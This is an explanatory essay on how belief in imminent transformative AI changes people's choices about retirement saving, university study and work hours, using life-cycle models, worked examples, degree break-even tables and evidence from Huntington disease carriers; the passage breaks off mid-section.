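# How belief in imminent transformative AI changes saving, schooling and effort

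## What does it mean to expect transformative AI soon, and which choices does it touch?

Transformative artificial intelligence (AI) is AI able to do most human work, or to change living standards or human survival on a very large scale. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek report in their *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”* that some leaders of the leading AI companies think AI could match human intelligence in less than five years. Some people who share that expectation have stopped paying into pensions, left university, changed jobs or taken on longer hours because of it.

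Some people who expect transformative AI soon save less, while others save or work more. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of human extinction, has put nothing into his retirement account for about ten years (Gioino 2026, *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade*). Elon Musk tells people not to bother saving because AI will make everyone rich (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2026, *Elon Musk says saving for retirement is irrelevant*). Others take much the same forecast as a reason to save. Both people who replied to *Has anyone here stopped saving for retirement?* (Annapurna 2026), a November 2026 post on the web forum LessWrong, thought stopping was a bad idea, and one had become more careful with money. *The Permanent Grind Class*, an essay on Silicon Valley, describes people who work harder than ever because they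 think only a few years remain in which to earn a secure place. *How much money should we be saving for retirement?*, a forum post, mentions both people who recommend saving nothing and people who recommend saving more than normal.

To predict what a person will do, we need to know not only their forecast but also what they think the AI will do to them, how sure they are, and what they would have to give up now.

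### What counts as transformative AI

The term "transformative AI" dates from 2016, when Karnofsky's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* set out the thinking of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. He roughly defined it as AI that brings about a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because that leaves a lot to judgment, he added more detailed conditions, any one of which would be enough. AI could do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing a technology that then drives such a transition. It could do the tasks that accounted for most full-time jobs in 2016, or for more than half of world wages, at about the cost of employing people. Or an AI-centred technology such as surveillance or autonomous weapons could drive the transition itself. Karnofsky wanted a broader term than artificial general intelligence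 (AGI), which usually means a machine that can perform any intellectual task a human can. For example, a system that excelled only at scientific research could transform the world without being AGI.

Muehlhauser (2019) wrote in *What Open Philanthropy means by “transformative AI”* that most people who come across the comparison with the industrial revolution misunderstand it. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, found it far from obvious what an advance would have to do to cause change on that scale. Economists have tried to replace the comparison with numbers. According to Wladawsky-Berger's (2025) summary of *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal define transformative AI as AI that raises the growth of total factor productivity (the output an economy gets from a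 given amount of labour and capital) to at least three to five times its historical average. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) uses a much stricter definition, under which unaided machines do every economically valuable task better than humans.

For somebody planning a life, the gap between those two definitions is large. Productivity could grow four times as fast as usual while most people still had jobs. If machines did every task better, it is hard to see what most people would sell. *What to Do If You Take AGI Seriously* (2026), an essay on career planning, separates four milestones that forecasters often run together:

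- competence at remote office work
- the ability to carry out long tasks with little supervision
- AI that speeds up AI research
- the replacement of most cognitive labour across the economy

Years could pass between AI becoming highly capable and the economy changing as a result. Agrawal and colleagues describe work by the economist Ben Jones in which physical experiments, regulatory approval and slow adoption hold back innovation even when machine intelligence is unlimited. A forecast that AI will pass some demanding test in 2030 is therefore a poor guide to wages in 2030.

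"Short timelines" is the usual name for the belief that transformative AI is more likely than not to arrive within about ten years. Karnofsky made a much weaker claim in 2016, that there was at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years.

### Three beliefs behind one forecast

People with short timelines can disagree completely about what happens next, and three expectations matter most for their plans.

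The *extinction belief* is the expectation that AI will soon kill everyone. A 30-year-old nurse who holds it might cancel her pension contributions and spend the money on travel, because she does not expect to reach 65.

The *abundance belief* is the expectation that AI will soon make everyone so rich that private savings hardly matter. A couple who hold it might spend their emergency fund on a new kitchen, trusting that machines will make housing and medical care almost free. Varghese (2026), in *If AI makes us richer, can you afford to save less?*, gives an example of how this could go wrong. AI cuts a family's monthly bills by 100 dirhams, but fewer shifts cut its pay by 400, leaving it 300 dirhams a month worse off. Some prices may also barely fall. Robots could make apartment blocks cheaper to build, but the rent near a good school would still depend on how many homes are nearby and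 how many people want them.

The *replacement belief* is the expectation that AI will soon make human labour nearly worthless while assets keep their value. A junior accountant who holds it might take weekend work and put the extra pay into shares, reasoning that her salary may not last but that companies owning the machines will keep earning. Two centuries of automation have raised average wages, and most economists expect that to continue, but Barnett, in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, argues that a technology able to substitute for workers in all tasks could break the pattern. Another essay, *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, argues against the common claim that money will not matter once AGI exists. In Silicon Valley, the popular version of this fear is that everyone who fails to get rich in time will become part of a "permanent underclass".

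Extinction and abundance are opposite outcomes for human welfare, yet expecting either makes a pension look pointless. The abundance and replacement beliefs can lead to opposite advice about saving even when they assume the same machines, because they differ on who will own the machines and whether governments will share out the proceeds. Forecasting what AI can do doesn't settle either question.

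Few people hold one of these beliefs in pure form. In *How have shorter AI timelines been affecting you*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one person describes moving the expected date forward by about 20 years within a few months, and compares it to a terminal diagnosis. This person still saves for retirement, spends more freely than before, and has changed career to work on AI. These choices make sense together for someone who takes several outcomes seriously. Suppose a woman of 30 gives a 35% chance to no transformative AI before she retires, 30% to replacement, 20% to extinction and 15% to abundance. She thinks transformative AI will probably come before she retires, but she also sees a 65% chance that she will be glad of her savings, under the first two outcomes. Under replacement, which makes up nearly half of that 65%, she would need them more than an ordinary pensioner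 does.

### A date and a spread of dates

People usually state their timelines as a year, such as "AGI by 2032". The year is normally a median, meaning the forecaster thinks AGI is as likely as not to have arrived by then. It doesn't show how the rest of the probability is spread. *The Economics of Transformative AI*, an early draft of a research agenda by Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal (2024), reports forecasts from Metaculus, a website that pools predictions. In late 2024, the median forecast there for an AI system able to outperform most humans at a broad range of tasks was 2032, and a quarter of forecasters expected it by 2027. Half of the probability lies after any median, and some of that may lie decades later. *What to Do If You Take AGI Seriously* cites a large survey of AI researchers, published in January 2024, in which respondents gave a 10% chance that machines would outperform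 humans at every task by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. The survey is old for this subject, but it shows how wide the spread can be.

How widely a person's forecast is spread matters a great deal for a pension. Suppose Ben and Ana are both 30 at the end of 2026, are due to retire in 2061, and have a median forecast of 2032 for transformative AI. Ben is almost certain that it will arrive between 2030 and 2034. Ana gives it a 50% chance by the end of 2032, a 25% chance between 2033 and 2061, and a 25% chance of coming later or never. Ben therefore sees almost no chance of reaching retirement before transformative AI arrives, while Ana sees a 25% chance, which is far higher than the risk of a house fire that people routinely insure against.

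Time also affects the two differently. If nothing transformative has happened by the end of 2032, Ana has to rule out outcomes to which she originally gave a 50% probability, and rescale the rest to add up to 100%. Her chance of "later or never" rises from 25% to 50% (0.25 divided by 0.50). She would then want a pension about twice as much as she did in 2026, but have six fewer years to build one up.

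Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, builds beliefs of this kind into a model of the whole economy. Households assign a probability to transformative AI arriving in each possible year, and revise these probabilities every year, as Ana does. The probabilities can add up to less than one, which leaves room for transformative AI never arriving. Maresca points out that "never" includes the case where someone builds AGI but it does not radically change the economy.

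### Saving, schooling and effort

Expecting transformative AI soon could affect almost any decision with distant consequences, including whether to have children. Choices about saving, schooling and effort are easier to study than most, because economists already have theories and data about them.

Saving means spending less than one earns to have more later, whether for old age, a house or a bad year. Schooling and training build *human capital*, the skills and knowledge that raise a person's future earnings. Students pay fees and give up wages they could have earned. Effort covers the hours people work, the jobs they choose and the careers they leave. Someone who works ten extra hours a week may be aiming for a promotion some years off, and someone who changes career at 35 usually accepts lower pay at first.

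In each case people give something up now for a later return, so the decision depends on their *horizon*, the length of time over which they expect to benefit from an investment. They also have to decide before anyone knows which future is coming. Varghese argues that by the time people find out what rent and care will cost them in old age, they may have only a few working years left to make up a shortfall in their pensions.

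The return on savings comes from assets, while the return on a degree comes from wages, so the accountant with the replacement belief has reason both to buy more shares and to doubt that a three-year qualification is worth the money. Savings are also easier to redirect than training, because an investor who changes her mind can sell her shares, but a student can't sell a half-finished degree. Effort is the hardest of the three to predict. If promotion in ten years no longer seems worth having, a person may ease off. But if the next three years seem to be the last in which work will pay, the same person may give up evenings and weekends, as the people in *The Permanent Grind Class* have done, even when they think the underclass scenario is unlikely.

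### When a shorter horizon is a mistake

A *distortion* is a change in behaviour that leaves people worse off than accurate beliefs would have. Beliefs are accurate here if they match the probability that the evidence supported at the time, whatever happens later. For example, a family that insures its house for 40 years and never has a fire still made a reasonable choice. People disagree about what probability the evidence supports for transformative AI, so they may be tempted to call anyone with a different forecast distorted.

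Acting on a short horizon can be rational, as when a man of 85 decides not to start medical school. If the chance of transformative AI within ten years really is high, it is reasonable to shift some spending and effort towards the present, and people who ignore the possibility may lose out. A student who wrongly expects nothing to change is also harmed by her belief if she spends eight years training for work that machines do more cheaply by the time she qualifies.

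People can go wrong by holding a forecast more confident than the evidence allows, or by holding a sensible spread of dates but acting as though only the middle ones were possible. One person who answered Annapurna addressed the second mistake, arguing that someone who sees an 80% chance of being dead in two years still needs a plan for the other 20%, since in that case a whole life lies ahead. *What to Do If You Take AGI Seriously* offers a stricter test, that advice should be worth taking even if nothing transformative happens for fifteen years. This would rule out most ruinous bets, but also some reasonable ones. Someone with well-founded short timelines might be right to save a little less, even though that would look like a loss after fifteen ordinary years.

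People with accurate beliefs can still make choices that leave everyone worse off. In Maresca's model, households save more to claim a larger share of future AI income, but because they all do so, no one's share grows and everyone consumes less. This is not a distortion by the definition above, since no one in the model is mistaken.

### Why evidence from other settings is needed

Until recently, few people expected transformative AI soon. The median Metaculus forecast was 2062 in 2020, 2042 in 2022 and 2032 in 2024. Pensions and degrees pay off over 30 or 40 years, so nobody has yet lived through the consequences of planning around this belief.

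Researchers have also rarely measured the belief and the behaviour in the same people. Press interviews and forum threads show only what a few unusually committed people who chose to come forward do. Surveys reach ordinary workers but tend to measure worry, which may lead someone to save more, save less or do nothing. In October 2026, for example, 40% of respondents to a survey by the pension provider TIAA said that AI in the workplace threatened their retirement plans (Cameron 2026, *Why Gen Z’s wealth-building future could be threatened by AI*).

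People have expected shorter lives before, because of inherited disease, epidemics and the fear of nuclear war. Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear strategy at the RAND Corporation during the Cold War, turned down its generous pension plan because he did not expect to live to collect it (quoted in Nielsen 2026, *No Need for Retirement When Utopia Is Around the Corner*). Such cases can show how strongly people respond when they expect less time. They fit the extinction belief best, but even there the match is loose, because a person with a fatal illness can still leave money to children who will outlive them. They are much less useful for studying beliefs in abundance or replacement, where people expect to live on in an economy that values their savings or skills very differently.

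## What should the belief do to saving, schooling and effort, in theory?

In the life-cycle model of saving, which Franco Modigliani and Richard Brumberg set out in the 1950s, people earn unevenly over their lives but prefer to spend fairly evenly, so they save in their best-paid years and draw the money down in old age. Real people often plan less carefully than this, but the economist Angus Deaton wrote in 2005 that he knew of nobody who disputed the model as a guide to how people ought to plan (quoted in Milevsky 2011, *Yaari's LifeCycle Model in the 21st Century*). It is therefore a useful standard for judging what someone who expects transformative AI soon should do, if they act sensibly on that belief.

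### How a hazard changes spending

Modigliani and Brumberg left out uncertainty about how long a person will live. Yaari (1965), in *Uncertain Lifetime, Life Insurance, and the Theory of the Consumer*, put it in, and the same reasoning works for a risk that the whole world will end. For somebody who faces such a risk, spending should grow each year at the rate

(r − ρ − δ) / θ

Here r is the real interest rate, the return on lending after inflation. Impatience, ρ, is the rate at which a person discounts enjoyment merely because it comes later. The *hazard rate*, δ, is the chance per year that the world ends, given that it has not ended yet. θ measures how much the person dislikes uneven spending.

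A dollar saved for a year earns interest at rate r. The person discounts next year's spending at rate ρ because they are impatient, and there is also a chance δ that nobody will be alive to spend the dollar. Spending should start low and rise if r is greater than ρ + δ, and start high and fall if r is smaller. The path is flatter in both cases when θ, the person's dislike of uneven spending over time, is large.

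Suppose r is 2%, ρ is 1% and θ is 1. With no hazard, spending should rise by 1% a year. A 50% chance of extinction within ten years is equivalent to a hazard of about 7% a year, which is close to the yearly risk of dying at 85 in Milevsky's mortality figures. With that hazard, spending should fall by 6% a year and halve in under 12 years. Someone who dislikes uneven spending more, with a θ of 2, would cut spending by 3% a year and take about 23 years to halve it.

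Conversely, people who expect to live longer should save more. In the economy-wide model in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), a rise in life expectancy leads workers to cut current spending by about 0.2% and save the difference.

The same rule applies to the abundance belief but not to the replacement belief, under which savings become more useful after the event, so the hazard is a reason to save.

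### One saver, several beliefs

An example shows how differently people would act under these beliefs. A woman earns 100 now and will earn 60 later, when she is older and works less. She earns no interest on savings and pays none on loans. Her utility is logarithmic (θ = 1), so each 1% rise in spending adds the same amount to her well-being whether she is rich or poor. She is not impatient.

With no AI belief, she splits her total income of 160 evenly. She spends 80 in each period, so she saves 20 now.

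If she sees a 50% chance of extinction before the later period, her later well-being counts for half as much. With logarithmic utility, she then splits the 160 two to one, spending about 107 now and 53 later, so she has to borrow about 7. A 50% chance of abundance leads to the same choice, because an extra dollar of savings adds nothing to her well-being whether she is dead or living in abundance.

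If she sees a 50% chance that her later wages will vanish, she saves about 41, because in that world she would have only her savings to live on and the last dollar saved would be worth a great deal. Part of the increase comes from her lower average wage. If she knew that her later wages would be 30, the average of 60 and nothing, she would save 35. The other 6 is *precautionary saving*, extra saving held against an uncertain fall in income. She would still save about 41 if the stock market boomed in the no-wage world, because the boom would make her richer there without changing how much she gains from saving the last dollar.

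| What she expects | Saves now | Spends now | Spends later if nothing changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI belief | 20 | 80 | 80 |
| 10% chance of extinction | 16 | 84 | 76 |
| 50% chance of extinction | borrows 7 | 107 | 53 |
| 50% chance of abundance | borrows 7 | 107 | 53 |
| 50% chance that later wages double | 10 | 90 | 70 |
| 50% chance that later wages vanish | 41 | 59 | 101 |
| 35% no change, 30% wages vanish, 20% extinction, 15% abundance | 29 | 71 | 89 |

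A 10% chance of extinction barely changes her plans. Belief in progress short of abundance, such as a 50% chance that her later wages double, halves her saving but doesn't lead her to borrow. The last row uses the probabilities of the 30-year-old woman in the previous section, who gives some weight to every outcome. Although she sees a 35% chance that her savings will be useless, she should still save more than someone who has never heard of transformative AI.

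These results depend on the example's other assumptions. If the government paid her 30 in the world without wages, she would save 29 instead of 41. If she disliked uneven spending more (a θ of 2), she would save about 6 with a 50% chance of extinction, instead of borrowing.

### What a mistake costs

Suppose the woman borrows 7 because she thinks there is a 50% chance of extinction, and the world survives. She then has about 53 to live on later in life, a third less than the 80 she would have had if she had saved as usual, and at that age she can do little to earn more.

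Over her whole life the loss is smaller, because she enjoyed spending 107 when she was younger. If extinction was never a real risk, her mistake lowers her well-being by about as much as a 6% cut in spending in both periods. Saving 20 as usual when there really is a 50% chance of extinction is about as bad, equivalent to losing between 5% and 6% of her spending. On these numbers, there is no general reason to ignore a well-founded fear of extinction when deciding how much to save.

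Getting the type of outcome wrong is a much greater worry. If the woman borrows because she expects extinction or abundance and her wages vanish instead, she has no income and owes 7. Saving by mistake does less harm. If she saves 41 for fear of losing her wages and nothing changes, she spends 59 now and 101 later, which is about as bad for her as a 4% cut in spending throughout. If everyone dies, she will have spent 59 in her last years when she could have spent 107, which is a real loss but better than being destitute. Someone who can't tell which outcome is coming should therefore lean towards saving.

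Few lenders would give an ordinary worker a loan against wages 30 years away, and anyone who borrows pays interest. The closest most people can come to borrowing 7 is to stop paying into a pension and spend their existing savings. If the woman could neither borrow nor save, she would spend 100 now and 60 later. Her later spending would then be 20 below the ordinary saver's, instead of 27 below.

### Why extinction differs from one's own death

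For saving, a 50% chance of extinction is quite different from a 50% chance of dying young, because people have ways of dealing with their own deaths that do not work when everybody dies.

An annuity is a contract that pays its buyer an income for life. Buyers who die early leave their money in the pool, so the survivors earn more than the ordinary interest rate. Milevsky, in *My Lunch with Professor Menahem Yaari*, credits Yaari as the first economist to include annuities in the life-cycle model. According to *Consumption, Investment, and Healthcare with Aging* (2019), Yaari found that people who do not want to leave an inheritance do best by putting their wealth into annuities.

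Barro and Friedman (1977), in *On Uncertain Lifetimes*, showed that if people can buy annuities and life insurance at fair prices, uncertainty about survival is not in itself a reason to prefer spending now. Several economists had thought it was. A lower chance of surviving to a given age makes spending at that age less valuable, but it also makes that spending cheaper to buy in advance, by the same proportion. The two effects cancel out, so the best plan is to spend the same amount each year for life.

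Suppose the woman faces a 50% chance of her own death before the later period and can buy a fair annuity. Half the buyers will die, so the annuity pays each survivor twice what she put in. She puts in about 13 and receives about 27 if she lives, which lets her spend about 87 in each period. If she instead faces a 50% chance of extinction, she spends 107 in the first period and 53 in the later one.

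Annuities matter for ordinary retirement too. Milevsky considers a 65-year-old who has $100 of savings, earns a 2.5% real return and strongly dislikes uneven spending. Without annuities, the best plan is to spend $4.61 in the first year, $4.01 at 85 and $2.98 at 95, in case the person lives a long time. With all the savings in annuities, the same person can spend $6.33 every year for life.

Annuities cannot insure against extinction, because they pay survivors extra out of the money of those who die, and extinction leaves no survivors. Life insurance and savings meant for children would also be useless, because no heirs would be left. In theory, a fear of extinction should therefore reduce saving by more than an equal fear of one's own death.

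### A risk that passes and a risk that stays

Two people who both believe there is a 50% chance of extinction within ten years can still need quite different pensions if they disagree about the risk after that. One thinks the danger will end within those ten years, because by then people will either have learned to control advanced AI or have died out. The other thinks the danger will continue at the same rate for as long as anyone lives.

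Suppose both are 30 and will retire at 65. The first believes the chance of reaching retirement is 50%. The second believes the chance of survival halves every ten years, so it falls to about 9% over 35 years. If the woman in the example held the first view, she would borrow about 7, as before. If she held the second, she would want to borrow about 47, leaving her with 13 later if she was wrong.

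The two beliefs also have different implications for saving as safe years pass. Someone with the first view should start to save again as the ten years go by, because each safe year leaves less danger ahead. Someone with the second view would still see a 50% chance of extinction within the next decade, however many safe years had passed. People who stop saving because of a forecast should therefore decide in advance what would make them start again. If the forecast always puts extinction ten years away, they would never go back to paying into their pensions.

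### Why people study when they are young

Ben-Porath (1967), in *The Production of Human Capital and the Life Cycle of Earnings*, treated skills as capital that a person builds, mostly by giving up pay. In his model, one more unit of skill is worth the extra pay it will bring over the rest of a career, which depends on the pay per year, the interest rate, how fast the skill decays and the years left until retirement. The young study more than the old mainly because they have longer to collect the returns.

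In symbols, a skill that adds w to yearly pay is worth

w × (1 − e^(−(r + d)N)) / (r + d)

where N is the number of years left, r is the interest rate and d is the rate of decay. With an interest rate of 4% and no decay, a skill that adds $1,000 a year is worth about $20,000 to someone with 40 working years left, $8,200 to someone with ten and $4,500 to someone with five. At retirement it is worth nothing.

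Ben-Porath points out that decay has exactly the same effect as interest. A yearly chance that AI will make the skill worthless also has this effect, and adds to the other two rates. If that chance is 7% a year for the whole career, the skill that was worth $20,000 to a young worker is worth about $9,000. A 20-year-old who believes this should value training only a little more than someone ten years from retirement usually does. Researchers have tested the general prediction on people who carry the gene for Huntington's disease, a fatal inherited illness.

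The full range of forecast dates matters here, as it does for pensions. Barro and Friedman show that people who don't know how long they will live should choose as much training as they would if they were certain to live for the average expected time. The average date in a forecast can be much later than the median, so a student with a median of 2032 but a good chance of dates after 2060 has an expected working life far longer than the six years until 2032.

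### How long a degree takes to pay for itself

The break-even horizon for a university degree is the number of years a graduate has to work before the extra pay covers the cost. The figures below are estimates for the United States.

The largest cost of college is the pay that students give up. Among full-time workers aged 16 to 24, men earn a median of $805 a week and women $725, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The midpoint, $765, comes to about $39,800 a year, or $159,000 over four years. Tuition is a much smaller cost for most students. *Trends in College Pricing and Student Aid 2026* (Ma, Warner and Edwards, 2026) puts the published price of a year at a public university at $12,290 for in-state students, but estimates that new full-time students pay only $1,920 on average after grants. People pay for food and housing whether they study or not, so those costs do not count.

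In 2025, median earnings for full-time workers aged 25 and over were $1,578 a week for those with only a bachelor's degree and $966 for those with only a high-school diploma, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor Force Statistics from the Current Population Survey*. The difference is $612 a week, or about $31,800 a year.

| Type of university and price | Tuition, four years | Pay given up | Total cost | Years of work to break even |
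|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public, same state, average after grants | $7,700 | $159,100 | $166,800 | 5.2 |
| Public, same state, full published price | $49,200 | $159,100 | $208,300 | 6.5 |
| Private nonprofit, average after grants | $69,100 | $159,100 | $228,200 | 7.2 |
| Private nonprofit, full published price | $185,400 | $159,100 | $344,500 | 10.8 |

These figures exclude tax and interest, and are for students who earn nothing while they study and pay the same price every year. With interest at 4%, the cheapest degree takes about 6.4 years of work to pay for itself instead of 5.2, so a student who starts in autumn 2026 and graduates in 2030 would break even in late 2036.

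*Is College Still Worth It?* (2025), an earlier Liberty Street Economics post by two economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, gives a similar estimate. It puts the cost of a degree at $180,000, including $150,000 in lost pay, and the extra earnings at over $32,000 a year, which implies about 5.6 years of work to break even. It estimates that the typical graduate earns a return of 12.5% a year over a full career, compared with long-term returns of about 8% on shares and 4% on bonds.

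The true break-even horizon is probably a little longer than the one in the table. The pay gap between graduates and others tends to widen over a career, so a new graduate gains less than the typical graduate of 45. Some of the gap may reflect abilities that graduates would have had anyway, although Liberty Street Economics notes that studies correcting for this find similar returns. Liberty Street Economics' *When College Might Not Be Worth It* (2025) also points out that some students take five or six years to finish. Each extra year adds about 1.3 years to the horizon. New York Fed economists also think a degree may not be worth it for at least a quarter of graduates, even without AI.

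Suppose two 18-year-olds start a degree in autumn 2026, and transformative AI will end the graduate pay advantage on the day it arrives. One shares Ben's forecast from the previous section, 2030 to 2034. He would have at most four years of higher pay after graduating, so the degree would lose him money. The other shares Ana's forecast, which includes a 25% chance of a date after 2061 or never. That case alone would give her at least 31 years of higher pay, or nearly eight expected years after multiplying by 25%. She needs 5.2, so on average the degree still pays for her. If the years between 2033 and 2061 count too, she also covers the 6.4 years needed once interest is included.

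The calculation is very different for a student already in the last year, who gives up about $41,700 to finish. Workers with some college but no degree earn $1,062 a week, so finishing adds about $26,800 a year and covers its cost after about a year and a half of work. Somebody who graduates in 2027 and expects transformative AI between 2030 and 2034 therefore has a good reason to finish, even though the same belief would have been a good reason not to start. The exception would be a student who could take an unusually well-paid job now that may be gone in a year.

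### The working life of the skill

The horizon that matters for training is the time during which the skill earns money. That can be much shorter than a person's life.

Economists have long debated this point. People in rich countries now live much longer and study for longer than they did in the 19th century, and many economists thought that longer lives had caused the extra schooling, as Ben-Porath's model seemed to suggest. Hazan (2009), in *Longevity and Lifetime Labor Supply*, argued that this could be true only if lifetime work had also risen as lives grew longer. It did not rise for American men born between 1840 and 1970, so longer lives could not explain the extra schooling in the way economists had assumed.

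Cervellati and Sunde (2013), in *Life Expectancy, Schooling, and Lifetime Labor Supply*, replied that more lifetime work is neither necessary nor sufficient for longer life expectancy to increase schooling. In their version of the model, schooling depends on the chance of surviving through the working ages, because that is when a degree raises earnings. Both sides agree that years of life after retirement add little to the value of a degree.

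A person who expects to live to 90 in a rich, automated world still has little time to use their training at work if AI will do that work by 2035. Believing that AI will bring abundance or replace workers should therefore discourage schooling about as much as believing it will cause extinction, even though people survive in the first two cases.

AI could also reduce a skill's value gradually, and the return on a degree would then depend heavily on the speed. If the pay advantage of the cheapest degree in the table shrank by 10% a year after graduation, the degree would take about seven years to pay for itself, not counting interest. If it shrank by 20% a year, the degree would never pay for itself.

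The advantage from education may not shrink. According to *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the effect depends on how easily buyers can replace one kind of task with another. If they can switch easily, AI lowers the price of the tasks it does well, and pay falls for mental skills that people can write down as rules. If they can't, the tasks that AI does not do become the bottleneck, and people with the skills to do them earn more. Without a reliable estimate of how easily buyers switch, we can't tell whether the value of education will rise or fall.

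*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that once a company can measure a job's inputs and outputs and check the results cheaply, the worker's pay has to compete with the cost of running a machine. Judgment that takes years to prove right or wrong should therefore hold its value for longer. The paper also recommends compressing years of experience into months of intensive practice with AI, which would spread the cost of training, like its return, over a shorter period.

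Students can't always choose such training. *Training for Obsolescence?* (2025) models schools that decide what to teach based on what skills earned before AI arrived. If AI has lowered the pay for a skill, these schools keep teaching too much of it. A student at such a school could be right to avoid a particular course but still overestimate how much of education has lost its value.

A degree also has benefits that the break-even figures leave out. Graduates are less likely to be unemployed or to work part-time, and a bachelor's degree gives them the option of further study, which Liberty Street Economics does not count in its estimate of the return. Better-educated people tend to be healthier and live longer, although Galama and van Kippersluis (2022), in *Human Capital Formation*, note that economists still dispute how much of this education causes. Many students also enjoy university,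 and forecasts about the 2030s don't reduce that benefit because it comes immediately. An 18-year-old who expects extinction but would rather study than work might reasonably enrol, even if she never expects to use the degree.

### Working less or working more

An hour of work can bring pay now, a better career later and, for some people, influence over how the future turns out. A belief in transformative AI affects each of these differently, so theory does not predict a single effect on effort.

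The case for working less is simplest for jobs whose main reward comes later. A junior lawyer may work 70 hours a week for the chance of becoming a partner in ten years. If she expects extinction or abundance before then, the partnership loses most of its value, and she should work fewer hours. Current pay also matters less to someone who spends more now. In the worked example, the woman who sees a 50% chance of extinction spends 107 now instead of 80, so an extra dollar adds 25% less to her well-being. If she dislikes overtime as much as before, she would need a third more pay to accept it.

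The replacement belief has the opposite effect. The woman who thinks her wages may vanish spends only 59 now, so an extra dollar adds 36% more to her well-being than it would without the belief. She should therefore accept overtime for about 27% less pay than she would otherwise want. If an hour of her labour sells for $50 this year and may sell for nothing in 2033, she should also do more of her lifetime's work now and rest later.

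By the same reasoning, study costs more for people with the replacement belief. A student gives up pay during some of the last years when it may be available, and with it the savings she expects to need most.

Some people work more because they hope to make extinction less likely or to improve what follows, reasons that don't depend on pay. In the model by Galama and van Kippersluis, people who can lengthen their own lives use extra money, skill or health to invest further, while people whose lifespan is fixed mostly spend what they have. Similarly, people who think the date of extinction is settled have reason to spend and rest, while those who think they could delay or prevent it have reason to work. The parallel is loose because people have far more control over their own health than over the fate of humanity, which a single worker may not noticeably affect.

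Working as hard as possible is not always best, even for people who can make a difference. Suppose a researcher can work 60 hours a week for three years before exhaustion forces him out of the field, or 40 hours a week for as long as he likes. The faster pace produces more work only if the deadline is less than four and a half years away. If he thinks there is a 50% chance that the deadline is later than that, he has to weigh the extra hours he would work in the early years against all the work he would lose in the later ones.

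### The race for wealth

Maresca models a race for wealth in which AI replaces all human labour at once but the total amount of labour in the economy stays the same. The wages workers used to earn go to whoever controls the AI. Households that are richer on the day AI arrives get a larger share of its labour, either because they can buy it or because they have more political influence, and this leaves less for other households. In the basic version, shares are proportional to wealth, so a household that is 10% richer gets 10% more AI labour.

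Each household then has an extra reason to save, because a dollar of capital earns its ordinary return and also gives the household a slightly larger share of all future wages if AI arrives next year. The more likely that is, the stronger the reason. But the households in the model are identical, so they all save more by the same amount, and nobody's share changes.

Suppose, in the earlier example, that there is a 50% chance that AI will take over all later work, and that the pay for it, 60 per household, will go to households in proportion to their savings. Each household then saves about 41, the same as the woman whose wages might simply vanish, because a household that saved nothing would get no share. Since they all save the same amount, each gets an equal share of 60. They all live on 59 now and 101 later, when they could have had 80 in both periods. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because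 every household would gain if they all agreed to save less, but each would do better by breaking the agreement.

Maresca also models the case where a household's share of the proceeds from AI does not depend on its wealth. Households still expect AI to raise growth from under 2% a year to 30%. Because they expect to be much richer, they spend more than the economy produces for the first 5 to 12 years and run down its capital. When wealth does determine the shares, households start by saving about 80% of everything the economy produces. The expected technology is the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the rule for dividing its proceeds. The race for larger shares also pushes up interest rates, which is one reason to look for signs of the belief in bond markets.

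Maresca calls the saving rates extreme, and no country is likely to save 80% of its output. Real households have bills to pay, and AI would probably replace workers gradually. The high saving rates also depend on the assumption that everyone has the same beliefs. Maresca takes his probabilities from a forecaster and from Metaculus, and he expects most households to think quite differently. If only a few people hold the replacement belief, they can gain from the race. A believer who saves 41 while her neighbours save 20 would end up with a larger share, at their expense.

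In Maresca's model, small differences in wealth can lead to very large differences in control over AI. In that case, the richest households have the most to compete for, and the poorest would gain little control by saving more. An accountant who works weekends to buy shares can still build up something to live on if her wages disappear, but she is unlikely to end up owning much of the AI that replaced her.

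## What do people do when they learn they carry a fatal gene?

Ben-Porath's prediction that people with fewer working years ahead will train less is hard to test. Stoler and Meltzer (2013) point out in *Mortality and Morbidity Risks and Economic Behavior* that comparing two groups with very different death rates usually means comparing different countries or periods, which differ in many other ways. Schooling may also lengthen life, so a correlation between schooling and lifespan wouldn't show which one affects the other.

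Huntington disease offers something close to a natural experiment, because chance determines who in an affected family inherits it. It is a degenerative brain disease that causes involuntary movements, cognitive decline and psychiatric illness, and about 30,000 Americans have it. Symptoms usually begin between the ages of 30 and 50, death follows about 20 years later, and there is no cure. A child of an affected parent has a 50% chance of inheriting the mutation, and everyone who inherits it will develop the disease unless they die of something else first. Since 1993, a blood test has shown for certain who carries it. Two sisters with the same risk can therefore learn that one will probably live to about 80 and the other to about 60.

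The economist Emily Oster and the neurologists Ira Shoulson and Ray Dorsey used this lottery to study long-term choices. Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2012), in a working paper called *Limited Life Expectancy, Human Capital and Health Investments*, estimated how much time the disease takes away:

| Person | Expected age at death | Expected age at which good health ends |
|---|---|---|
| No mutation | 79.1 | 79.1 |
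| Mutation, no symptoms at 25 | 60.4 | 44.8 |
| First symptoms at 25–30 | 47.9 | 31.4 |
| First symptoms at 17–24 | 41.1 | 24.5 |

A healthy 25-year-old who carries the mutation can expect almost 20 fewer years of life than one who does not, and about 35 fewer healthy years. The 35-year figure is somewhat too high because the estimates leave out the other illnesses of old age.

### Degrees after a test result

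The data come from COHORT, an observational study of Huntington families at 44 research sites, which recruited most of its participants through doctors' appointments and relatives. Oster and her colleagues first compared 114 people who learned that they carried the mutation with 36 who learned that they did not. All of them took the genetic test before they were 30 and had no symptoms before 35.

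Among the carriers, 36% finished a bachelor's degree, compared with 66% of the non-carriers. The gap was still 30 percentage points after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, race and country. The estimate is imprecise because there were only 36 non-carriers. Based on the reported significance level, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 10 to 50 points.

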